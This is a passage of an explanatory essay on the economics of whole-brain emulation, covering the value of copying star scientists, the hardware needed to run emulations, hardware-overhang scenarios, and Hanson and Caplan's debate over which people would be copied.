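A well-funded company that owned the copies could also give each one excellent equipment and assistants, which would recover part of the lost advantage. But it could do the same for the ordinary chemists it already employs, so we should credit that gain to the better setting and not to the copying. On Shockley's account, the factors behind a scientist's output multiply, so a bad setting would greatly reduce that output. An emulated chemist without robots or human hands to run her experiments lacks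 one of those factors, and her other gifts cannot make up for it.

### What colleagues lose when a star dies

A scientist's own papers don't show how much she contributes to other people's work. This contribution is hard to measure because good scientists tend to choose good collaborators. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, got around the problem by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors and compared most of them with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had not died.

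After a star's death, the coauthors' publication rate, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover. The fall became statistically clear only after three or four years, which is about how long the coauthors might take to use up the star's last ideas or need a new grant. Each star had 47 of these coauthors on average, so their combined loss equals the output of two to four coauthors, although this counts papers they wrote together more than once.

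Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, and they found little sign that losing a powerful friend mattered. Coauthors did not suffer more when the star had been especially well funded or had sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The loss was larger among coauthors who worked on the topics most similar to the star's, at an estimated 12.2 per cent. It also seems to have been larger when the star was highly cited, though that difference was only weakly significant. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every kind of patronage, such as influence over journal editors.

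This supports the case for copying, since a copy would bring ideas. Coauthors at the star's own institution also lost no more than those elsewhere, so much of a star's value to colleagues seems not to depend on being in the same building. An emulation could presumably have the same kind of influence through a screen. This second result is less conclusive than it looks, because the institution may have taken steps to make up for the loss locally.

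However, the deaths show the effect of going from one person with a particular mind to none, whereas copying would go from one to two, and then to a thousand. Colleagues may lose a great deal when their only source of certain ideas dies, but may gain little from a copy of a star they already talk to every week. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that another group of researchers may slowly expand when a dead star's circle shrinks, in which case science as a whole loses less than the coauthors do.

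### The first copy and the thousandth

All the multiples so far compare one outstanding researcher with one average researcher. Multiplying them by a thousand to estimate the value of a thousand copies assumes that every copy is worth as much as the first, which is unlikely. A company deciding whether to run one more copy should care about its marginal value, meaning how much it would add to the group's total output. That may be far lower than the group's average output per copy.

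Since copies of one chemist think alike, they notice the same promising projects. Suppose she can see 100 of them, and each copy picks one at random, without asking the others, and finishes it. A hundred copies would complete about 63 different projects, because some would choose the same one. A thousand copies would complete practically all 100, an average of a tenth of a project each, and the thousandth would have less than one chance in 20,000 of picking a project that no other copy had taken. Coordination would prevent the overlap among the first hundred copies, but the other nine hundred would still have nothing new to work on.

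This example is too pessimistic in some ways. Finished projects reveal new ones, and several copies could share a large project and complete it years earlier. An outstanding chemist probably also has many more good ideas than she has time to pursue, so the first few copies could be worth nearly as much as she is. Different researchers in a field also duplicate effort, but copies of one person should start doing so sooner.

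Funding also limits what copying can gain. In the model that Bertolotti and colleagues use, research needs both funding and time, and a researcher doubles her output if she gets twice as much of each. Copying her multiplies only the time. If the two inputs mattered equally in the simplest equation of this kind, a thousand copies sharing the original's grant would produce about 32 times as much as she did (roughly the square root of 1,000). They would need a thousand times the funding to produce a thousand times as much.

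The same model suggests that some of the gain is available without emulation. Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that total scientific output could rise by about 160 per cent if existing funding and research time went to the people who would use them best, though this too may be an upper bound. But a human researcher, however well funded, can work only so many hours a day, and copying would remove that limit.

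More copies also raise the best result by much less than they raise the total. Suppose the original would write 100 papers and her thousand copies write 100,000. In the Q-model, if luck is drawn independently for each paper, the most-cited of the 100,000 would typically have only about six times as many citations as the best of her 100. The total matters most when we want many solid results, such as tests of candidate drugs. A thousandfold increase in effort gives a much smaller improvement when we want one great discovery, and smaller still if the copies keep choosing similar projects.

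At some point it becomes better to copy somebody else. Suppose that the earlier chemist, who can see 100 projects, produces 25 times the average, and that a second chemist, at the 1-in-100 level, produces 6.2 times the average but sees different projects. If the copies choose projects at random, then after about 140 copies of the first chemist, another copy of her is worth less than the first copy of the second. That number depends heavily on how many projects each of them can see, which nobody has measured for any scientist.

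## How many emulations the first hardware could run

If a finished human brain emulation existed at the end of 2026, each copy would need something like a leading supercomputer, and all the AI chips in the world could run about 2,000 copies. But human emulation is probably decades away, so how many copies could run at first will depend largely on how much computers improve before researchers finish the scan and the model.

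The count is a division. An emulation needs arithmetic, which engineers measure in operations per second (one operation is a single addition or multiplication), and memory to hold the current state of every neuron and synapse. The number of copies that a machine can run at human speed is the smaller of two results:

copies = min(operations available ÷ operations per brain, memory available ÷ memory per brain)

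A machine with enough processing power for ten emulations but enough memory for three can run only three. Running them more slowly would reduce the processing power they need but not the memory, since a slow emulation has as many synapses to store as a fast one.

### What one brain costs

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at several levels of biological detail. Each estimate multiplied the number of parts by the operations per part in each time step and by the number of steps per second. For a model of the voltages along every neuron, the roadmap assumed 10¹⁵ small compartments, 1,000 operations per compartment per step and 10,000 steps per second, or 10²² operations per second.

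AI Impacts (2015) gives figures of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ for the three levels that the workshop's participants found most plausible. The lowest is for a model that treats each neuron as a simple unit that fires or stays silent. The highest is for one that also tracks about a hundred chemicals in each compartment. A computer barely able to run one brain at the highest level could run ten million at the lowest, if arithmetic were the only limit.

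The roadmap also projected when each level would become affordable. Its optimistic projection, that a million dollars would buy 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2019, has already failed. The American supercomputer El Capitan reaches 1.74 × 10¹⁸, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such machines at $600 million. The roadmap's cautious projection, based on ordinary computers, was 2042.

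Zanichelli and colleagues give their own estimates for two models. The simpler one is again a network of units that fire or stay silent. The more demanding one divides each neuron into five compartments and lets synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. It needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 98 per cent of them for the brain's 170 trillion synapses. This is about 700 times less than the roadmap's figure for a similar model, mostly because it uses eight operations per synapse at each step, while the roadmap's figure assumes a thousand per compartment.

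Neither model can form lasting memories, and both leave out the brain's non-neuronal cells and the slower chemical signals between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Nobody knows which level of detail would preserve a researcher's skill, so every estimate of how many copies the hardware could run depends on a guess about the biological detail required.

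### From operations to chips

An informal estimate from 2026, much of it worked out with the help of an AI system, calculates how many H100s the five-compartment model would need. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick for AI hardware. The estimate is rough, but its steps show which assumptions matter.

An H100 gets most of its speed from circuits that multiply large, dense grids of numbers. A brain model cannot use these circuits because its connections are sparse and irregular. The rest of the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, so 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second would take about 209,000 chips. Moving the data takes even more chips, because a model that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second has to read about 27 billion gigabytes from memory each second. Even with generous assumptions about reusing data, one emulation would need between 400,000 and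 a million chips.

Most of those updates are unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second and no signal reaches a given synapse during nearly all the steps. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, using one calculation to work out how the synapse has changed since the last one. At one signal a second, this takes about 100 operations per synapse per second instead of 80,000.

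The saving for the whole brain is smaller because the neurons still need updating at every step. Those updates account for 2 per cent of the original work, so event-driven methods can cut the total by a factor of about 50 at most, less than the several orders of magnitude that Zanichelli and colleagues expect. The 2026 estimate assumes a factor of about 25, after allowing for the overhead of sending signals between chips.

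The estimate also includes long-term learning, which roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory, and assumes that many of the numbers are stored less precisely, which lets each chip work twice as fast. After all these changes, roughly 9,000 chips could do the arithmetic for one emulation, but storing the state of its synapses would take about 44,000. That state takes up about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes), and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes.

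The estimate gets below 40,000 chips by assuming that the weakest synapses can be deleted. Moderate pruning reduces the requirement to around 20,000 chips, the estimate's central figure, and aggressive pruning reduces it to 10,000. Nobody has tested this assumption on a detailed brain model, and it is particularly uncertain for copies of experts, because some of what a chemist learned last year may be in weak synapses. For a faithful copy of a particular person, 40,000 chips seems a safer figure than 20,000.

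Extra chips would not make the emulation much faster. Every chip has to finish each step before the model can start the next, and at ten times human speed a step would have to take no more than 10 millionths of a second. With 20,000 chips, the neurons' arithmetic alone takes about 11 millionths. Perhaps five times human speed is possible if the connections between chips are good enough. The largest attempt so far, a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, ran about 120 times slower than a brain.

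### What the world's chips could hold

The same estimate assumes a world stock equivalent to 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027. A newer count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks sales by the main chip makers, broadly agrees. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, puts the total at more than 15 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Two more years at that rate would turn 15 million into about 100 million.

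If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, 100 million chips could run 5,000 emulations, and one per cent of those chips could run 50. The table shows how much the number of emulations depends on the model, using 100 million H100s in every row.

| Model of the brain | Operations per second | Memory (petabytes) | Emulations on 100 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple firing neurons (2008) | 10¹⁸ | 8 | 1,000 |
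| Voltages along each neuron (2008) | 10²² | 10 | less than 1 |
| Voltages and about 100 chemicals (2008) | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | less than 1 |
| Five compartments, every synapse updated at each step | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 | 100 to 250 |
| Five compartments, with learning and the simplifications | about 10¹⁸ | 1 to 3.5 | 2,500 to 10,000 |

If the roadmap's middle figure is right, all the AI chips in the world in 2027 could not together run one emulation at human speed. The count in the last row is also less precise than it looks, because analysts convert newer chips into H100 equivalents by computing power, while the emulations would run out of memory before they ran out of computing power.

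A single owner could have much more than 1 per cent of the chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, an average of about 14 per cent each. A firm with 14 per cent of the 2027 stock could run about 700 emulations if it used its chips for nothing else.

At $2 per chip per hour, a common rental price, one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. If it ran at five times human speed, each hour of its thinking would cost $8,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. On the most favourable of the earlier assumptions about ability, each copy of an outstanding chemist would do about 11 times as much as an average chemist, so an hour of its thinking would be worth perhaps $2,200. The copies would lose money until the rental price fell by a factor of about 4 if they ran at five times human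 speed, or about 18 if they ran at human speed.

Buying the hardware would not help much. Epoch AI reports that the New Carlisle site built by Amazon for Anthropic, for a time the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion. It could run 35 emulations at $1 billion each, which is more than a copy of Hanson's contract lawyer could borrow for her hardware.

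Electricity is another constraint. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City. An emulation running on 20,000 of these chips would use around 13 megawatts, while a human brain uses about 20 watts. Five thousand emulations would need nearly 70 gigawatts at the same efficiency.

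### Could a brain's work be done more cheaply?

A detailed model may do far more arithmetic than the brain's thinking requires. In a 2020 report now published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing it would take to match the brain's performance on tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One adds up the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Another takes a part of the brain whose job existing software can roughly do, such as early vision, and scales up the computing that software uses to the whole brain.

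His central estimate was about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1/14,000 of what the five-compartment model requires before its simplifications. An H100 can reach that speed if the program can use the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits. By this estimate, 100 million chips could do the work of 100 million brains.

The lower figure does not automatically apply to emulations. Carlsmith's estimate is for software that matches a brain's performance by any method, and nobody knows how to write such software from a scan. An emulation has to reproduce how one particular brain works, including any inefficiencies.

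Engineers might get closer to Carlsmith's figure by distillation, which means training a small neural network to imitate a large one, as they already do with AI models. A network trained on the activity of an emulated chemist could plausibly predict her next few seconds of speech. But her value as a researcher lies in how her ideas develop over months, and the full emulation might have to run for months to produce training data that captures this. If the network reproduced only her behaviour, it would also be a simulation of her, not an emulation.

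### The technology that arrives last

These counts describe a finished emulation on the hardware of 2026 or 2027. The first real emulation will run on whatever hardware exists when the last requirement is met. If that requirement is computing power, the first team will have been waiting for a machine big enough for one emulation and won't be able to run a second. If it is scanning or neuroscience, computers may have been powerful enough for decades, and the surplus computing power, called a hardware overhang, would allow many copies to run at once.

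Shulman and Sandberg made this argument about AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), responding to forecasts that cheap hardware as powerful as a brain would bring human-level AI within two decades. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), describes two possibilities. If the software is easy, someone will write it as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it, and the number of copies will then grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If the software is hard, AI will arrive late, on computers much more powerful than it needs, and the change could be very sudden. Sandberg finds it hard to argue consistently for an AI breakthrough that is both late and gradual.

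He adds that the same applies to emulation, with neuroscience in place of software. Zanichelli and colleagues find that El Capitan has 540 times the memory of Japan's Earth Simulator, from about twenty years earlier. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes would hold one emulation of 3.5 petabytes. If memory kept growing at the same rate, a leading machine thirty years later would hold more than 12,000. A ten-year delay would give about 23 times as many copies as no delay.

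The owners of those future computers will already be using them, most likely for AI, so emulations would have to be worth more per chip than the work they displace. Hardware designed for AI may also be poorly suited to emulating brains, as the H100's fastest circuits already are. An overhang therefore limits how many copies could run, but the number that actually run depends on what someone is willing to pay.

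### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely each order of arrival is. A Monte Carlo model is run many times with randomly drawn values for its uncertain inputs, which produces a spread of results. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures.

In each run, the model picks a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars and a level of biological detail, from a range centred on detailed models of the neurons' electrical activity. It then draws a possible path for the price of computing by fitting an S-shaped curve to historical data, so that progress eventually levels off. Hardware is ready when the budget buys enough operations per second for one emulation. Serious research on scanning starts at a random date within 30 years and takes about a decade, give or take a decade. The time needed for neuroscience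 varies much more widely. Emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

Hardware came last in 56 per cent of the futures, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. The median date was 2064 among futures in which emulation arrived, but in a fifth of all the futures computers never became good enough.

For each future, Sandberg also calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy when emulation first arrived. He chose that sum because it is roughly the price at which an emulation starts to compete with a human worker. When hardware came last, a million dollars always bought between a thousandth of an emulation and one, because the project had just spent its whole budget, somewhere between a million and a billion dollars, on a computer for a single emulation.

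When neuroscience or scanning was the last technology to arrive, the most common outcomes were below 1,000 emulations per million dollars, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth 10¹⁶. These extremes come from futures in which the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computing has been getting cheaper for decades. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible they are. They probably deserve little weight, because the model treats the necessary detail and the time needed for neuroscience as independent. The less detail an emulation needs, the sooner researchers are likely to understand the brain well enough to build one, which leaves less time for spare hardware to build up.

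The percentages are also sensitive to the assumptions. Sandberg got 32 per cent for hardware, 17 for scanning and 51 for neuroscience with an older set of price data. When he replaced the S-curve with a steady exponential trend, the median date moved to 2115, hardware almost always came last and the overhang was usually small. He calls the probabilities "highly model-dependent" and says many of the inputs are his own guesses.

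Some of those inputs are now dated. The main price data come from a 2006 paper, before AI companies began buying chips by the hundred thousand. The model's largest budget is a billion dollars, but a single AI data centre can now cost 35 times as much. The model also leaves out memory, because Sandberg expected memory to be sufficient many years before processing power was. The opposite is true in the 2026 estimate, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled while memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold.

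Larger budgets and slow progress in neuroscience both make it more likely that hardware will be ready first. If the five-compartment model is detailed enough, a billion dollars can already buy the hardware for about one emulation, while the data needed to build it are decades away. In that case an overhang is the most likely outcome, and there might be little time to adjust between the first copy and the ten-thousandth. If the brain has to be modelled at the level of its chemistry, hardware could still come last, and the first emulation might be the only one for years.

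### From 50 copies to 5,000

If there is no overhang, the number of copies grows with the computing power their owner can afford. A firm that starts with 50 emulations and wants 5,000 needs 100 times as much computing power, which takes about 6.6 doublings.

The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, 6.6 doublings take five years. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate at which 6.6 doublings would take just under four years. If capacity doubled only every two years, they would take 13 years. Both faster rates come from a period of exceptional investment in AI, and growth in sales has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold.

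Capacity for emulations might grow faster than these figures suggest. Epoch AI has a separate index of how well chips run AI models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It rose 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic alone rose 2.6-fold. Emulations have similar needs, and at 4.6-fold a year, a hundredfold increase would take about three years. However, a detailed brain model could benefit less than AI models do.

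A firm can get some of its doublings from chips it already owns. If its 50 emulations use 1 per cent of the world's chips and it owns 14 per cent, it can run 700 copies by reassigning the rest of its chips. The remaining 2.8 doublings would take about two years. Better software that cut an emulation's needs from 40,000 chips to 10,000 would add two doublings without new hardware, provided that the pruned copies could still do their jobs.

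### The head start of de novo AI

A new AI model doesn't usually go through this slow growth, because training it takes far more computing than running it. When training ends, the developer can immediately use its large cluster to run many copies of the model.

In February 2025 the largest AI data centre, Colossus 1, had the computing power of 200,000 H100 chips, which could run ten brain emulations. A leading AI model might need 8 to 16 of these chips per copy, so the same data centre could run between 12,500 and 25,000 copies. Even if future models need 100 chips each, it could run 2,000.

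Emulation has no comparable training stage, because the original researcher learned over decades in her own brain. The project's main expenses would be microscopes, laboratory work and neuroscience, none of which would provide computers for running copies. Running an emulation also takes a lot of computation by the standards of AI training. A year of the five-compartment model without its simplifications would take about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, compared with about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026.

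The contrast would be weaker if building the emulation required a great deal of computing. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that fitting a brain model to experimental data can be very demanding, and they found no reliable estimate of how much computing this would take for a whole brain. If a team needed a huge cluster to fit the model of its first chemist, it could use the whole cluster to run copies of her once the emulation worked.

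## Why a few hundred people might supply all the copies

An owner with enough hardware for thousands of copies has to decide whom to copy. The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to narrow the choice to very few people. In a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), he guessed that most emulations would come from "maybe 300 humans" out of seven billion. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), his book about an economy run by emulations, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. A clan is his term for all the copies descended from one original. On the site of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he again refers to the best few hundred. These are rough guesses, and the book also mentions that there could be many more clans.

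### Equal running costs

Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation depends on its speed and not on whose brain it copies, so a Nobel laureate's emulation would need about as much hardware as a mediocre chemist's. He also assumes that employers can get as many copies of the best worker as they will pay to run.

Copying removes a protection that ordinary workers have today. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him because her time is limited and worth more in surgery. If she could be copied, another copy could do the typing on the same hardware that an emulated secretary would need. To keep a job, an emulation would have to be the best or nearly the best at it.

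Competition then lowers pay, as it did for the contract lawyers in Hanson's 1994 essay. He estimates that once 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated brains, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Most of the extra pay for skill would disappear, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. In a passage from the book reproduced on Econlib, he also assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI workers, whose pay could fall towards the cost of running them if other essential inputs stay scarce.

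Suppose the hardware to run a copy costs $100,000 a year, and each copy from the best clan can test 100 chip designs in that time. Competition pushes the price of a test down to $1,000, which just covers the hardware. A copy from a clan that is 2 per cent less productive tests 98 designs and earns $98,000, which is $2,000 less than its hardware costs. A human who was 2 per cent slower could accept slightly lower pay, but this emulation can't, because even its full earnings don't cover its hardware.

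More clans can survive if pay stays above the cost of hardware. If the best clan earns m times its hardware cost, another clan can survive by producing at least 1/m as much. The table applies this to ten million scientists whose output is lognormally distributed, with σ measuring the spread as before.

| Best clan's pay, as a multiple of hardware cost | Output needed to survive, relative to the best | Scientists who qualify if σ = 1 | Scientists who qualify if σ = 0.5 |
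|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 95% | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | about 30 | about 700 |
| 4 | 25% | about 700 | about 75,000 |

Hanson's factor of four is therefore compatible with a few hundred clans or with tens of thousands. The number will be reliably small only if pay falls much closer to the cost of hardware. Pay should fall that far in many jobs, because a clan that earns four times its costs has good reason to make more copies.

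### How second-best clans survive

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that an emulation's pay would cover its hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the same type of job. Training, the need for a second competitor, and differences between jobs all help clans that are not quite the best.

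A clan that is 2 per cent worse at testing chips might be 3 per cent better at writing the test software, and would then take over writing the software. If there were 1,000 types of job and each surviving clan led in five of them, there would be 200 clans. There would be more if talents were more specialised.

Training costs protect a clan that already has the job. Suppose training the first copy for a job costs $1 million, and the training can then be copied for free. The existing clan has already spent this money. A newcomer that is 2 per cent more productive gains about $2,000 a year from each copy, so it needs about 500 copy-years to recover the cost. That takes less than three weeks with 10,000 copies at work, but 50 years with ten, by which time the job may no longer exist.

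Employers would also want a second supplier in case the first clan demanded more pay or turned out to have a serious flaw. Giving a tenth of the work to a clan that is 2 per cent less productive raises the total cost by only about 0.2 per cent. If every employer did this, the 200 clans in the earlier example could become 400.

Finally, employers can act on a 2 per cent difference only if they can detect it. In chip tests they can, because thousands of copies can do the same task and employers can compare the averages. In research, luck hides small differences. Given the variation between papers in the Q-model, employers would need about 18,600 papers from each of two clans to detect a 2 per cent difference in ability with reasonable confidence. They could still identify a researcher who was twice as good as her rivals, but they would often have to choose among the leading candidates by reputation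 or guesswork.

### The people worth copying

Hanson expects firms to choose people who are smart, conscientious and well adapted to life as an emulation. He thinks they are also likely to be married, religious, agreeable, calm and morning people, because he associates these traits with productivity. He compares typical emulations to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

An emulation needs hardware even while it rests, so willingness to work long hours could matter more than a small advantage in skill. A copy that works eight hours a day uses three hours of hardware time for each hour of work. One that works 12 hours a day, as Hanson thinks many would, uses only two, so it could be a third less productive per hour and still cost no more for the same output.

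Ending copies after a short task saves even more. Hanson calls such a copy a spur. A spur that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third of the hardware of a copy that also rests for 16. A clan that accepted this could compete with one that did not, even if the other clan was almost three times as productive per hour, as long as the work did not depend on remembering the day before. Research usually depends on such memory, so spurs would be more useful for checking a proof than for developing a theory. Hanson expects spurs to see their ending as a decision not to remember something. Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, doubts this and says the practice could cause a great deal of conflict.

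The original must first agree to be scanned. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to use people at the peak of their careers, who presumably have the most to lose. If only one scientist in 1,000 accepted the scan, the copying and the working conditions, a project choosing from ten million scientists would have 10,000 candidates. With σ at 1, the best candidate would typically be less than a quarter as productive as the best of the ten million. The first clans might therefore come from people who were very good and unusually willing to be scanned, some of them perhaps already terminally ill.

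Those people could keep their lead after better candidates came forward. Hanson expects the first originals to benefit from filling many kinds of job early and gaining experience. Their training would already be paid for, and employers would know how they worked. He also thinks members of common clans would discriminate against less common ones. However, he expects later scans to be of younger people, who are better at learning, and emulated minds to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience. An early clan could avoid this inflexibility by restarting from a saved copy, but that copy would have to relearn the later work.

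### Caplan's docile workers

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, agrees that most emulations would descend from a small number of exceptional people but disagrees about who they would be. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that the "entire analysis hinges on which people get emulated", and that no standard academic theory predicts this. In Econlib's list of his ten criticisms of Hanson's book, he asks why owners would not copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint.

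Caplan (2016) expects most emulations to be slaves in practice. He argues that most people would not regard them as human, that humans would at first control which brains to copy, and that self-interested owners would select for docility. In another post on Econlib (2016), he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners need not spend resources frightening them into obedience.

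Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In *Caplan on Age of Em* he says the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by threats of pain. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* he reports that he used dozens of articles on productivity while writing the book and never found one claiming that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that this research covers workers who are free to quit. He gave the counterexample of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, worked in fear of execution, and quickly produced a bomb.

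That example shows that frightened people can do difficult technical work, but not that they do it better than free people, and whether a bomb works is unusually easy to check. Caplan says that harsh quotas backfire when owners know little about what their slaves can produce. He thinks owners of emulations would know a lot, because they could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives and see what they achieved. This might work for chip testing, but Hanson has the better case for research, where an owner would often punish bad luck. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, also points out that an owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would be reviewing three or four years of their work.

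Hanson's other replies are weaker. In *Caplan Debate Status* he argues that, because the first scans destroy the brain, the first originals must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. But an original could be wrong to expect decent treatment, and her copies might be unable to enforce what she was promised. He also argues that slavery offers little profit when pay is close to the cost of hardware. But if pay were four times that cost, an owner who paid only for the hardware would save three-quarters of the wage bill.

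Some of the disagreement between Caplan and Hanson doesn't affect how many people would supply the copies. When Caplan checked five random pages of Hanson's book for Econlib, he judged Hanson about 80 per cent wrong. Hanson counted 63 per cent wrong from the same comments, and said the figure would be 31 per cent if Caplan did not assume that emulations are robot-like. Either man's selection rule could produce a few hundred clans, but the two rules would select very different people. A clan that never questioned its employer would be a poor choice for research.

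### Markets that choose differently

Hanson's analysis covers a competitive market with little regulation, after the first upheaval is over. A law could change the outcome by limiting the number of copies of each person. With a limit of 1,000, a million emulations would have to come from at least 1,000 originals. Hanson thinks such limits would need strong global coordination and surveillance, because businesses would make hidden copies and places without limits would outgrow the others. Limits would be easier to enforce while each emulation needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide.

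Ownership also affects how many clans survive. Suppose one company holds the only scan of the best chip tester and charges other firms to use it. If the second-best clan is 2 per cent less productive and available for the cost of its hardware, the company can charge about $2,000 a year per copy before customers switch. At that fee the two clans are equally good value, so both can survive. Hanson expects some emulations to be "open source", meaning that anyone may copy them and give them almost any job, which would limit what owners of better emulations could charge. If a valuable scan were stolen, its owner could lose the entire fee.

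A monopolist might also copy very few people, but they would not necessarily be the best researchers. A government with the only working emulations might prefer officials it trusted, and a company might scan its founders. Neither would lose business over this choice until a rival offered copies of more productive people. A few firms already hold most of the world's AI chips, so the first emulations could well arrive in a market with few buyers.

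### A few chemists, each in great number

If a tenth of Hanson's 1,000 clans worked in research, 100 people would supply most of the scientists across all fields. Three or four of them might be chemists, each with thousands or millions of copies. Science today draws on millions of different people, many of them less able than those 100, with different teachers and different ideas about what is worth trying. In his check of the book, Caplan asks whether having such similar innovators would change how innovation happens. Hanson replies that most innovation has come from many small improvements and that he does not understand why emulations would be different.

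The example of the chip testers does not carry over to research, so Caplan's question needs a better answer. The thousandth copy of a chip tester is worth as much as the first if there are enough chips to test, but copies of one chemist run out of new projects. In the earlier example, a chemist can see 100 projects. After three copies have chosen at random, the fourth has a 97 per cent chance of choosing a new one. A copy of another chemist, 2 per cent less productive but with different projects in mind, would already be worth more. If the first chemist's copies coordinated perfectly, the other chemist's copy would be worth more only after the first 100 copies. A 2 per cent gap in productivity therefore need not put a clan out of business in chemistry, even if it would in chip testing.

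A competitive market should therefore support more clans in research than in routine work. Hanson similarly suggests that large clans would tend to serve mass labour markets, while smaller ones would more often fill specialised jobs. He also expects good teams to combine people with different information and styles of thinking.

The market could still support too few viewpoints. A laboratory that runs an unusual chemist pays for all of her hardware, but other laboratories can use much of what she discovers. Managers may also find it safer to choose the clan that everyone else uses. Public funders could correct this quite cheaply. If hardware cost $100,000 a year per copy, running 1,000 copies from clans that were 5 per cent less productive than the best would lose about $5 million a year in output, plus the cost of scanning and training the extra people.

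## How copies diverge, and why their learning cannot be merged

All the copies of one chemist would see the same hundred projects on the day she was copied, but they would then diverge. After a year, a copy working on battery materials and one working on antibiotics would have different knowledge and different ideas about what to try next. This would give the group some of the variety it lacked at the start. But nobody knows how to combine what two copies have learned in one brain, so each copy can share only what it can explain to the others.

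### Knowledge and values

If the chemist was 45 when she was scanned, two copies that have worked apart for five years still have 90 per cent of their past in common. They share much less of their working knowledge, because what a researcher knows about current methods, results and colleagues comes mostly from recent years.

Research needs copies to diverge in knowledge, but divergence in values (their loyalties, their ambitions and what they would refuse to do) is more worrying. Suppose one copy joins a team developing a drug and another joins the team checking its safety. After a few years, the first may think the safety team is obstructive and the second may think the developers are reckless. They could agree on every fact about the drug and still want different decisions. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers ending copies before their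 values can drift, which would also end their learning.

Hanson expects clans to hold together fairly well, with members trusting each other more than identical twins do today. In a book excerpt on Econlib, he suggests that if an emulation makes a plan and then splits into many copies to carry it out, the copies will probably feel that they are all one person. But copies that openly disagree will feel more like different people. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement and emphasise early memories over recent opinions.

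This would be a bad policy for a clan of researchers, because the copies differ in their recent opinions and could use those differences to correct each other. A laboratory would want copies that argue about a reaction and still share their data. It may be hard to get this disagreement without risking cooperation, since the same years of experience change both what a copy knows and what it wants.

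### Why two brains cannot simply be averaged

An emulation's connections are stored as numbers in a file, so an obvious way to merge two copies is to average the numbers. This would be easier for copies than for emulations of two different people, because copies started with the same neurons. Software could match each connection in one copy to its counterpart in the other, at least until each had grown connections that the other lacked.

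Learning one thing slightly changes many connections, and each of those connections helps to store many other things. No single connection holds the fact that a catalyst fails when wet. An engineer who compared an emulation's file before and after a week's work would find a vast number of small changes, and could not tell which came from learning about the catalyst and which from an argument at lunch.

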